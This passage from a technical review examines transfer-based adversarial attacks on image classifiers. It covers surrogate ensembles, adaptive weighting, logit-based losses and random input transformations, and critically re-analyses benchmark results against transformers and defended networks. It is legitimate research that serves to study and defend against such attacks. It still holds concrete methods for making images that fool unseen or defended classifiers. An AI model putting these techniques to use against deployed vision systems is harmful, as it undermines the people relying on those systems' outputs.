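provided that curvature and distance are uncorrelated. An image should therefore transfer well if the loss is flat around it and if every network has a minimum nearby. Chen and colleagues call such an image a common weakness of the networks.

In the one-pixel example, low curvature means a small h, and minima that are close together mean a small s². Adding surrogates reduces only the part of the loss proportional to 1/T. A solution with less curvature and closer minima reduces that part and also the ½hs² that would remain even with unlimited surrogates. If such solutions exist, a better search could partly make up for a small ensemble.

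Their method has one component for each property. To find flat regions, it first takes a small step that makes the attack less successful and computes the gradient from there. This favours regions where the loss is low even for nearby images that are worse for the attack. To bring the minima closer together, it takes a small step for one surrogate after another and uses the total movement as the direction for the main step. Because each gradient is computed after the steps for the previous surrogates, the total movement is partly towards images where the surrogates' gradients agree more.

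The theoretical argument for the second component has a gap. Near a minimum, a smaller gradient usually means a smaller distance to it. If the surrogates' gradients g₁ to gₖ add up to zero, as they do at an unconstrained minimum of the summed losses, then

sum of the squared lengths of the gradients = −2 × (sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs).

Raising these dot products towards zero therefore shortens the gradients and should bring the minima closer. But the algorithm raises the cosines, which do not depend on the gradients' lengths. If the gradients of two surrogates add up to zero, their cosine is −1 whether the minima are close or far apart. The argument therefore supports raising the dot products at such a point, but not necessarily the cosines.

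To check whether their method finds images with these properties, Chen and colleagues computed untargeted images on six surrogates, using momentum either alone or with their method. They then continued the attack on each of several unseen networks that had been hardened against attacks, using that network's weights to find its nearest minimum. Plots of the loss between each image and these minima show a flatter surface and closer minima for their method. This matches the theory, but the method changes flatness, distance and transfer together, so the plots do not show which property is responsible for the change in transfer.

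The gradients agreed only slightly more with the full method than with momentum alone. The average cosine rose from 0.024 to 0.032 between surrogates and unseen networks, from 0.061 to 0.076 among unseen networks, and from 0.185 to 0.193 among surrogates. The last two values may be much higher because they include each network's cosine of 1 with itself. Six such cases among 36 pairs would contribute 0.167, leaving averages of only about 0.022 and 0.032 for different surrogates, almost the same as between surrogates and unseen networks.

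This account applies to targeted attacks without a change of sign, unlike the decomposition of Yao and colleagues. It describes a loss that the attacker wants to lower, which can be the cross-entropy loss for the target label. Chuan Liu and colleagues later used the method for targeted attacks and found that extra surrogates helped it more than they helped plain momentum. This result agrees with the theory, but it could also mean that the method is better at optimising many losses at once.

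## Which networks should the ensemble contain, and how many?

Theory favours large ensembles of loosely related networks, but it gives an attacker no usable numbers. In experiments with up to 64 surrogates, the targeted success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of surrogates doubled. The choice of networks also mattered. Four convolutional networks attacked together often fooled transformers but almost never made them give the target label.

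### Each doubling adds about the same

Chuan Liu and colleagues collected 64 ImageNet networks, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, to use as surrogates. The seven victim networks had other designs, including Swin (a transformer), ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. They used 100 photographs and five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). No pixel value could change by more than 8, half the usual cap. They randomly drew ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 surrogates. They ran 40 steps of the common-weakness method on each ensemble, combined with random changes to the image's frequencies.

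If T is the number of surrogates, the success rate on a victim roughly followed

success rate = α · log T + C.

C is the rate expected with a single surrogate, and α sets how much each doubling adds. For a given target class, α was the same for victims of the same design, while C varied with the victim, the target class and the settings. The measured rates typically differed from the fitted lines by 5 to 6 percentage points. A rate estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the lines fit about as well as the data allow. A slightly curved line might fit equally well.

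A logarithmic law means that each added surrogate helps less than the one before, although Chuan Liu and colleagues describe the relationship as exponential convergence. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 adds no more than going from one to two. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of surrogates. On one graphics card, Cai and colleagues needed about 2.4 seconds per image with 4 surrogates, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20.

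The line must flatten eventually, because log T grows without limit but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If a victim gave the target label 70% of the time with 64 surrogates and each doubling added 5 percentage points, the formula would reach 100% at 4,096 surrogates. Real attacks would probably level off earlier, since some victims rely on features that no available surrogate shares. Untargeted attacks have less room to improve. Chuan Liu and colleagues had to lower the cap to 2 to see a trend, because success otherwise soon reached 100%. In the untargeted tests of *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, success rose quickly up to about 20 surrogates and more slowly up to 40.

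The five target classes were probably easier to reach than the exact labels used in most other tests. ImageNet has five labels for domestic cats, such as "tabby" and "Siamese cat", but no general "cat" label. It has about 60 labels for birds, several each for cars and ships, and none for deer. Chuan Liu and colleagues do not list the labels they counted for each class. Suppose a victim labels 20% of the altered images "tabby", 15% "tiger cat" and 10% "Egyptian cat". The success rate is 45% if any cat counts, but only 20% if the target label is "tabby". Their rates therefore cannot be compared with matching rates for single labels, but the comparison between small and large ensembles is still valid.

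Plain averaging did not follow the line. With the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, success for "cat" still rose with the number of surrogates, but it stayed lower than with methods that make the gradients agree more. Chuan Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, which they say cancel out and stall the attack.

A small average gradient does not shorten the attack's steps, because the momentum method uses only the signs of its running total and so moves the pixel values by the same amount at every step. A more likely problem is that the signs become unreliable. When large gradients nearly cancel, the sign of the remainder depends on which networks are in the ensemble, and it can flip from one step to the next.

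### Relatives and strangers

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* directly tests whether an ensemble should mix designs. Each ensemble had four surrogates, either all from one family or one from each of four families. The attacks were untargeted, with a cap of 16 and ten steps. The averages below cover two transformers and four defended networks. They leave out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, two other victims that are closely related to some of the surrogates.

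| Four surrogates | Average success on six victims | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG networks | 55.2% | 45.4% |
| ResNets | 65.6% | 51.2% |
| Dual-path networks | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| DenseNets | 69.9% | 58.3% |
| One from each family | 71.9% | 59.2% |

The mixed ensemble did best, but it beat the four DenseNets by only 2 points. The gap between the best and worst families was almost 15 points. Mixing is still a good choice for an attacker who does not know which family is best, because the mixed ensemble scored about 7 points above the average of the four families.

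Mixing convolutional networks with transformers is less straightforward. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) tried different proportions of the two on CIFAR-10, again with untargeted attacks. They allowed a maximum change of 8 and weighted all surrogates equally.

| Surrogates | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ViT-Base |
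|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 52.9% | 4.2% |
| Three transformers | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| The same three transformers and ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 21.2% |

Transformers worked as surrogates for a convolutional victim, but convolutional networks hardly worked for a transformer. Part of the difference arose because one of the three transformer surrogates was a small version of the victim ViT-Base. Adding ResNet-18 to the ensemble helped against a larger ResNet but nearly halved success against ViT-Base. More surrogates are therefore not always better against a particular victim, even if they help on average across many victims. Mixing the two kinds of network had no such harmful effect in the ImageNet tests of *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*.

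The difference between convolutional networks and transformers matters far more when the attacker wants a particular label. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted images in 10 steps on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together and tested them on four transformers. In a separate test, they computed targeted images in 300 steps with a plain ensemble. Both tests used 1,000 images and a cap of 16.

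| Victim | Untargeted: any wrong label | Targeted: target label |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 0.9% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 0.9% |

Wang and colleagues name the four surrogates only for the untargeted test, so the targeted column may come from a different set. In the targeted test, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 each gave the target label at least 98.9% of the time, so they were almost certainly surrogates. VGG-16 gave it only 40.4% of the time and may have been an unseen victim. If so, the attack transferred fairly well to another convolutional network but hardly at all to transformers.

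The attack may also have given too little weight to the surrogate VGG-16. Wang and colleagues describe the plain ensemble as averaging probabilities, which gives little weight to a surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled. If so, averaging the losses instead might have improved transfer, though the transformers would still have been unseen.

Four convolutional surrogates did much better in the 2017 experiments, where the left-out network gave the target label 11% to 46% of the time. But the left-out networks were also convolutional, and the changes to the images were about twice as large.

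### Adaptive weights

Several methods replace equal weights with weights that change during the attack. AdaEA, the method of Bin Chen and colleagues, favours surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. In each round it takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss that this step produces on every other surrogate. It divides that loss by the loss that the other surrogate's own gradient would have produced. For K surrogates, the score of surrogate i is

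ρᵢ = β · (average of these ratios over the other K − 1 surrogates),

and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. Bin Chen and colleagues set β to 10. If two surrogates have ratios of 0.9 and 0.7, their scores are 9 and 7, and their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

AdaEA also skips pixels on which the surrogates disagree. Each surrogate's gradient has three slopes at a pixel, for red, green and blue. AdaEA computes the cosine between these triples for each pair of surrogates and leaves the pixel unchanged in that round if the average is −0.3 or lower.

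On CIFAR-10, with two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, AdaEA raised average untargeted success against eight victims from 26.6% to 45.1%. Most of that gain came against transformers. In a separate test, the filter alone roughly doubled success against them. On ImageNet, average success rose much less, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

Stochastic variance reduced ensemble (SVRE) uses a technique from network training. It first computes the average gradient over all surrogates. It then takes several small inner steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate, and corrects that surrogate's gradient for its known deviation from the average. This keeps the direction steadier than following one network at a time. In the ImageNet test of Bin Chen and colleagues, SVRE scored within 0.01 points of plain averaging.

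Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that equal weights are suboptimal and that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain ensembles. In support they cite SVRE, AdaEA, the common-weakness method and SMER, which learns the weights by reinforcement learning. Their untargeted results hardly support this conclusion. The first column of figures below gives their published averages over 13 networks. Four of these are the surrogates, on which almost every attack succeeds, so the second column averages only the nine unseen victims, which are four transformers and five defended networks.

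| Attack | Published average, 13 networks | Average, nine unseen victims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| Common-weakness method | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% |

Of the four methods, only AdaEA beat the plain ensemble, and by less than half a point. The common-weakness method did 9 points worse on the unseen victims.

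Including the surrogates distorts the targeted averages even more. The plain ensemble averages 26.2% and SVRE 9.6%. The plain ensemble's average is higher because of its success on the networks it attacked directly. On the nine transformers and defended networks, it reached the target label only 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.9% for SVRE.

The targeted results also do not give adaptive weights a fair test. AdaEA made Inception v3 give the target label 78.2% of the time, but ResNet-50 only 19.9% and VGG-16 only 0.5%. If these networks were its surrogates, it failed even on networks it attacked directly. Its weighting rule may be responsible. AdaEA gives more weight to gradients that raise the other surrogates' losses, which is right for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for the target label, so the same rule would favour the least helpful gradients unless it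 were reversed. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the method.

Two of the four methods, SVRE and SMER, do better in other experiments. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* reports average success rates for untargeted attacks, over unseen victims only. With momentum and four surrogates, plain averaging reached 72.6%, the common-weakness method 73.2%, AdaEA 73.8%, SVRE 79.8% and SMER 80.4%. When the attack also smoothed its gradients, SVRE's lead over plain averaging shrank to 3.5 points and SMER's to 2.1, while AdaEA and the common-weakness method fell below plain averaging. More complex weighting can therefore help, but how much depends on the surrogates and the rest of the attack.

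### Many versions of one network

MBA ("more Bayesian attack") had the best untargeted result among the benchmark's ensemble attacks. It fine-tunes a trained network once to estimate a range of plausible weights, draws several sets of weights from that range, and attacks the resulting networks together. An attacker needs only one extra training run to get many surrogates.

MBA's advantage over the plain ensemble was even larger in the targeted test. The four transformers gave the target label to between 14.8% and 68.5% of MBA's images, averaging 41%, but each gave it to less than 1% of the plain ensemble's images. A similar method, SASD-WS, averaged 38% on the same transformers. It retrains the surrogate to flatten its loss, then rescales its weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned networks.

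According to the theory, independent surrogates help more, so such closely related ones should add little. The fine-tuning probably helps instead by making each surrogate better to attack. Ghost networks, which are variants created by randomly disabling connections without retraining, support this reading. They averaged only 30.1% on the nine unseen victims in the untargeted test, far below the plain ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, but MBA's sampled networks also share one origin. The comparison is not clean, because the ghost networks scored 99.3% on ResNet-50 but only 51.6% to 77.4% on the other three supposed surrogates, which suggests that their attack used ResNet-50 alone.

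### New surrogates at every step

An attacker can also use many networks without paying for all of them at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* proposes drawing a few surrogates at random from a larger pool in every round, averaging their logits and taking one step with momentum. In the main test the pool held 20 networks and each round used four. The untargeted success rates, averaged over eight unseen victims, were:

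- 72.6% with the same four surrogates in every round
- 88.4% with four surrogates drawn afresh in each round
- 93.2% with all 20 surrogates in every round

Drawing surrogates at random thus achieved about three quarters of the gain from using the whole pool, with a fifth of the computation. It took 5.9 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 36.8 for SVRE and 88.7 for AdaEA, which has to test every surrogate's gradient on every other surrogate.

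Changing the networks from round to round mattered more than using a wider variety in each round. In a smaller test on four defended networks, letting the attack draw three surrogates from a pool of four raised average success from 30.8% to 35.1%. Using all four in every round added only 0.1 percentage points more. Avoiding repeats also helped. When each round used two of the 20 networks, success was 85.5% if the attack worked through the whole pool before reusing a network, and 83.5% if it drew freely.

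All of these tests counted any wrong label as a success. For targeted attacks, the method might help by preventing the image from settling on a solution that works on only a few networks. It could also make the attack harder, since the image must keep the target label through steps computed on networks that push it in different directions.

### Letting the victim choose the weights

An attacker who can query the victim can use its replies to adjust the surrogates' weights. In the surrogate ensemble search of Cai and colleagues, 20 surrogates start with equal weights of 0.05. The attacker computes an image from the weighted losses and submits it. If the victim does not give the target label, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two new images, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by the same amount, rescaling the weights so they still add up to 1.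 The attacker submits both, keeps the image that brings the victim closer to the target label, and moves on to the next surrogate. The method requires a victim that reveals its scores.

With VGG-19 as the victim and a cap of 16, targeted success rose from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50. On the full set of 1,000 images, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time after an average of 3.0 queries. Against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, it needed only 1.8 queries on average and succeeded more than 99% of the time. The average for DenseNet-121 rose from 1.02 queries when the target was the network's second most probable label for the original image to 2.20 when it was the least probable.

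The 54% success rate at the first query is a pure transfer result, because the attack has not yet used any output from the victim. The rate is high for targeted attacks with this cap, probably in part because the surrogates included VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16, which are related to the victim. On ViT-L/16, a large transformer, the first image succeeded only 18% of the time, although the surrogates included a smaller ViT. That is still far more often than the plain ensemble of Wang and colleagues succeeded on any transformer.

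Changing the weights may contribute less to the later gains than the method's design suggests. Fifty queries allow about 25 adjustments spread over 20 surrogates, so most weights change only once or twice, by about a tenth each time. Cai and colleagues also tried adjustments from 0.001 to 0.02 and found little difference. Each round also appears to start from the best altered image so far, which gives the attack more steps as well as more attempts. They report no control run with equal weights and the same number of steps and attempts, which would show how much the reweighting adds.

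A second experiment supports this doubt. Cai and colleagues recorded the sequence of images produced by searches against VGG-19, then submitted them in the same order to six other networks that returned only labels. Although the weights had been adjusted for VGG-19 and not for these victims, five of the six gave the target label at some point for nearly all photographs, and success on ViT-L/16 rose from 18% to 63%. An attacker with many attempts evidently gains a lot without tuning the ensemble to the victim.

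### How much is luck?

Two surrogates can share a design and training data and still produce images that transfer to different victims. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only their random starting weights, and used two as surrogates and 100 as victims. For each of 100 photographs, they made 100 altered images on each surrogate, with matching attack settings, and checked whether corresponding images had the same outcome. An attack counted as a targeted success if the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

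The two surrogates agreed on 82% of targeted outcomes and 80% of untargeted ones, but mostly because many images failed whichever surrogate was used to make them. When Katzir and Elovici left out images that had fooled no victim, agreement fell to 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones. They conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular image will fool a particular victim, even with full knowledge of the victim's design and training data.

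Their attack exaggerates the role of luck because it searches along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the images very close to it, where a small difference between two networks decides the outcome. Attacks that use the whole permitted change push the image further into the region for the wrong label, where small differences matter less. Averages over many images can also be stable even when single outcomes show low agreement.

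Chance still affects comparisons between small ensembles. Chuan Liu and colleagues saw large variation between random ensembles when T was small, so they call their law statistical. Wang and colleagues' benchmark compared methods for untargeted attacks on a single set of four surrogates. Differences of a point or less between methods, such as AdaEA's lead over plain averaging, could easily reverse with a different set.

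### Victims with defences

Wang and colleagues' benchmark included five defended networks, most of which almost never gave the target label. One was adversarially trained, one averages its answers over noisy copies of the image, and three clean the image before classifying it. Of those three, HGD uses a trained denoiser, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures.

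The plain ensemble reached the target label on at most 0.1% of images for each of the five. MBA and SASD-WS reached 56.8% and 76.3% against HGD but stayed below 1% on the other four. SVRE reached 18.1% on the third cleaning system, and one attack on a single surrogate scored between 36% and 70% on all five.

Untargeted success rates on the same victims are much higher, but they overstate the attacks' effect. The plain ensemble fooled the adversarially trained network 43.4% of the time, while a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50 alone fooled it 39.7% of the time. The similarity suggests that this network mislabels many of the photographs regardless of the attack.

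Chuan Liu and colleagues are far more optimistic about targeted attacks on defended victims. By enlarging the ensemble, they raised success by more than 20% on adversarially trained networks, more than 30% on DiffPure and more than 70% on HGD. Their cap of 8 was only half that of Wang and colleagues, so larger changes to the images cannot explain the difference. Several other features of the design could:

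- They used up to 64 surrogates, including transformers, where the benchmark's plain ensemble used three or four convolutional networks.
- Their attack looked for flat solutions and varied the image's frequencies at each step, which should make the alteration harder to clean away.
- Their target classes were broad, so a victim may have had several ways to give a matching answer.
- Their adversarially trained victims were different networks. One had learned from images computed on other networks with one-step attacks, a form of training that gives limited protection against stronger attacks.

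The two studies barely disagree about HGD, since MBA and SASD-WS also beat it with exact target labels. Their results on DiffPure are harder to reconcile, because both studies tested it and every ensemble attack in the benchmark reached the target label on less than 1% of images. However, a large ensemble is not the only way to defeat DiffPure, since the single-surrogate attack mentioned above succeeded 39.1% of the time.

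A third set of results is inconclusive. In a test that *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* describes as targeted, the average success rate against four adversarially trained networks was 22.1% with three fixed surrogates and 33.1% with three drawn in each round from a pool of four. But the paper defines success as misclassification and does not say that this test required the target label. The figures may well count any wrong label, because Dong and colleagues had success rates below 1% against networks of the same kind, even with six surrogates and a cap three times as large.

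The way the alterations look suggests one reason large ensembles might get past a cleaning system. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that the patterns became more recognisable as they added surrogates. When they raised the cap to 64, the altered pictures showed fur for cats, tyres for cars and antlers for deer. A system that removes noise would tend to leave such features in place. But at that cap people can see the features too, so the picture no longer fits the definition of an adversarial image.

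## Is an ensemble needed, or was the attack on one network too weak?

Single-network attacks failed in 2017 partly because of how researchers optimised them. The cross-entropy loss stops improving an image once the surrogate is nearly certain of the target label, which can happen long before other networks give that label. Later researchers changed the loss, ran hundreds of steps and randomly altered the image at each one. Using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they got some unseen networks to give the target label more than 70% of the time. Success stayed below 10% for many other pairs of networks, and attacking several surrogates together still raised it considerably.

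### How the gradient fades

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for target label t is

loss = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

Its slope is pₜ − 1 with respect to the target label's logit and pⱼ with respect to the logit of any other label j. The table gives the first slope when only one other label has a noticeable probability.

| Target label's lead over its rival, in logits | Probability of the target label | Slope for the target logit |
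|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.0009 | −0.9991 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

The slope shrinks by a factor of about 20,000 between the first row and the last. The 2017 attack was vulnerable to this because it used Adam, which divides each slope by the typical size of earlier ones. Once slopes are thousands of times smaller than at the start, the image hardly changes. The loss had stopped falling after 100 steps only because the surrogate already gave the target class a probability close to 1.

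Most later attacks move each pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of its slope, so small slopes do not shorten their steps. Li, Deng and colleagues argued in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) that fading gradients still harm these attacks through their use of momentum. Dong and colleagues' momentum rule rescales every gradient to the same size before adding it to a running total. After 20 steps, the newest gradient is only one of 20 equal contributions, so it can barely change the total's direction. Li and colleagues averaged over ten images and found that successive changes to the image became very similar in the last few steps, which they called "noise curing". A fixed direction suits an untargeted attack, which only has to leave the correct label's region, but a targeted attack has to steer towards one particular region.

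Their remedy replaces cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry that applies to points inside a ball of radius 1:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Distances stretch towards the edge of the ball. A point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, a point 0.9 of the way is 2.9 from it, and a point 0.99 of the way is 5.3 from it. Li and colleagues scale the surrogates' logits to fit inside the ball and place the target label almost on its edge, so the gradient grows as the attack gets closer to the target. They also don't rescale the gradients, so the newest ones get more weight. A second term, the triplet loss, pushes the image away from its correct label.

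They tested the method on six ordinary ImageNet networks, using five as surrogates and the sixth as the victim, with 20 steps and a cap of 16. Average targeted success on the victim rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both terms. Success on the surrogates also rose, from 81.2% to 88.2%, so some of the gain may have come from the attack making faster progress in its 20 steps.

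### Raising the target logit for 300 steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, proposed a simpler loss, −zₜ, which omits the softmax function. Minimizing it raises the target label's logit, and its gradient with respect to that logit is always −1, however confident the surrogate becomes. They also questioned the usual limit of about 20 steps, which researchers had carried over from untargeted attacks. Targeted success kept rising long after the point where untargeted success levels off.

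They attacked 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, using the dataset's target labels and a cap of 16. Every attack combined momentum, gradient smoothing and random image resizing. The table shows the percentage of images that the victim classified as the target label.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
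| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 38.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception v3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
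| VGG-16 → Inception v3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Inception v3 → VGG-16 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The logit loss has a large advantage only after many steps. When images made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, it led by 2.4 percentage points after 20 steps and by about 30 after 300. A 300-step attack took about three seconds per image on one graphics card.

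The often-quoted 72.5% is the best of twelve results. After 300 steps, the logit loss averaged 22.7% over all pairs, with half of them below 10%, while cross-entropy averaged 9.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry signals past some layers. They suspect that Inception v3 is hard to fool because its design is unusually complex, but they did not test this.

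The choice of target label also mattered, especially for cross-entropy. When the target was the second most probable label for the original image, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the least probable label, the rates fell to 25.1% and 52.8%. Liu and colleagues hand-picked labels far in meaning from the photograph, the kind of target on which cross-entropy does worst. *Logit Margin Matters* reports almost the same rates for the logit loss, but only 7.0% for cross-entropy with the least probable label, so the size of the gap between the two losses for that label is uncertain.

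With several related surrogates, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Zhao and colleagues repeated the leave-one-out test on the six networks that Li and colleagues had used. After 20 steps, the average success rates were 51.6% for cross-entropy, 56.8% for the Poincaré method and 57.8% for the logit loss. After 100 steps, they were 87.7%, 84.4% and 88.1%, so the Poincaré method had lost its advantage over cross-entropy.

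In a harder version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues used three of the four networks in the table above as surrogates and the fourth as the victim, so that no surrogate resembled the victim. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy and the Poincaré method. Both the logit loss and cross-entropy improved greatly on their results with single surrogates, while the Poincaré method was sometimes the worst of the three. Zhao and colleagues attribute its poor results to steps that became too large and overshot. That explanation is doubtful, because the attack changes each pixel value by a fixed amount regardless of the gradient's size.

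### Is fading the whole explanation?

A constant slope cannot be the only advantage of the logit loss. Carlini and Wagner's loss, which raises the target logit's lead over the highest other logit, also has a constant slope if the attacker sets no limit on the lead. Yet images made with it transferred much less well than those made with the logit loss. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues reported an average difference of 20% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suggest that suppressing other labels interferes with raising the target logit.

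The full gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why this could matter. With respect to the pixels, it is

sum over all other labels j of pⱼ · (gradient of zⱼ − gradient of zₜ).

When pₜ approaches 1, all the weights pⱼ shrink, but their proportions still determine the gradient's direction. If the target logit is 12 and the only two other labels have logits of 2 and 0, the label with logit 2 gets 88% of the weight. The attack then mostly separates the target label from its strongest rival on the surrogate, and the strongest rival may well be different on another network.

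*Logit Margin Matters* tests spreading this weight by dividing all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 5, the two rivals in the example get 60% and 40% of the weight. With a very large T, every label gets nearly the same weight. The contributions of the other labels then roughly cancel, because the last layer's weights sum to almost zero across labels, and only the push on the target logit remains. The logit loss is therefore close to cross-entropy at a high temperature. The table shows targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

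| T = 0.5 | T = 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

A higher temperature also delays saturation. With ordinary cross-entropy, the target label's lead on the surrogate stopped growing at around 10 logits, after which the target logit and its rivals fell together. With T = 5 or T = 20, the lead kept growing. These results do not separate the effect of later saturation from that of the weights on rival labels, because the temperature changes both. They do show that pushing down rivals can help, since T = 5 beat the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, T = 5 did worse, transferring to ResNet-50 6.9% of the time against 11.6% for the logit loss.

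### Random resizing as a supply of surrogates

Better losses alone would not have made single-network attacks effective. When Zhao and colleagues tested the three added techniques separately, targeted success remained poor with momentum or gradient smoothing but rose substantially with random resizing. Using all three together worked best.

At each step, the attacker randomly resizes the image, pads it with a border, runs the result through the surrogate and traces the gradient back to the original pixels. If f is the surrogate and R is one particular resizing, then f(R(x)) is also a classifier of the image x, with its own gradient. A new R at each step therefore acts like a new surrogate, much as in the attacks that draw new networks from a pool each round. Patterns that work only at one size and position push the image in unrelated directions from step to step, so they largely cancel, while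 patterns that work under many resizings accumulate.

Unlike a true ensemble, all these variants share one set of weights. An alteration that exploits a peculiarity of ResNet-50 at every size and position will still work however much the image is resized. Gradient smoothing has a similar purpose, since it approximates an average over shifted copies of the image. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it helps less because it uses the same shifts at every step.

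Random transformations also slow the attack's convergence. The time limit in the 2017 competition may explain why Sangxia Huang found them harmful to targeted attacks, because an attack that needs hundreds of steps could seem to fail if it is stopped after a few dozen.

More varied transformations can improve transfer much further. Object-based diverse input (ODI) renders the altered image on a random three-dimensional object, such as a pillow or a book, under random lighting and from a random viewpoint. *Logit Margin Matters* reports that Inception v3 assigned the target label to 67.4% of images made on ResNet-50 with ODI and the logit loss, compared with about 10% for ordinary resizing. Replacing the logit loss with a newer one added only 2 percentage points. Against two adversarially trained networks, ODI still succeeded less than 2% of the time.

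### One ResNet-50 against transformers

Wang and colleagues' benchmark also covers targeted attacks on a single surrogate. The table shows how often each network gave the target label to images computed on ResNet-50. The last four columns show transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
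| ODI | 98.8% | 28.9% | 5.4% | 16.7% | 40.2% | 16.9% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 38.1% | 63.7% | 46.0% |
| Everywhere attack | 99.8% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 84.3% |

L2T learns during the attack which combinations of transformations to apply. The everywhere attack divides the image into small regions and attacks them together, so that evidence for the target label appears throughout it. Clean feature mixup randomly blends the surrogate's internal signals for the altered image with those for ordinary photographs.

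L2T averaged 74% on the four transformers, compared with 41% for MBA, the best ensemble attack in the same benchmark. Varying the images can therefore improve transfer more than adding a few networks. The comparison provides little evidence about combining the two approaches, because the ensemble attacks did not include these transformations. Attacks with the same number of steps can also require different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step.

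L2T was designed for untargeted attacks. The four methods designed for targeted attacks average 20.7% over the benchmark's 13 networks, and the five others average 31.9%. These figures do not match the benchmark paper's conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better than those designed for untargeted ones.

One of those five, OPS, is the attack that did so well on all the defended networks, but its scores there are suspicious. They are higher than its scores on any undefended network except its own surrogate. On the adversarially trained network it scored 45.2%, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. Untargeted attacks usually fool that network 40% to 50% of the time, so OPS's scores on defended networks may count any wrong label as a success. If so, its 39.1% on the cleaning system DiffPure is not evidence of targeted success. L2T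 reached 86.8% on the denoiser HGD but less than 3% on the other four defended networks.

### Why does the logit attack do worse in the newer benchmark?

The logit attack made VGG-16 give the target label 62.7% of the time in the 2021 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper but only 22.8% of the time in the 2026 benchmark. Some of the difference arose because the 2026 attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Even if every image that reached its label on VGG-16 also reached it on ResNet-50, only 40% of the images that fooled the surrogate transferred to VGG-16.

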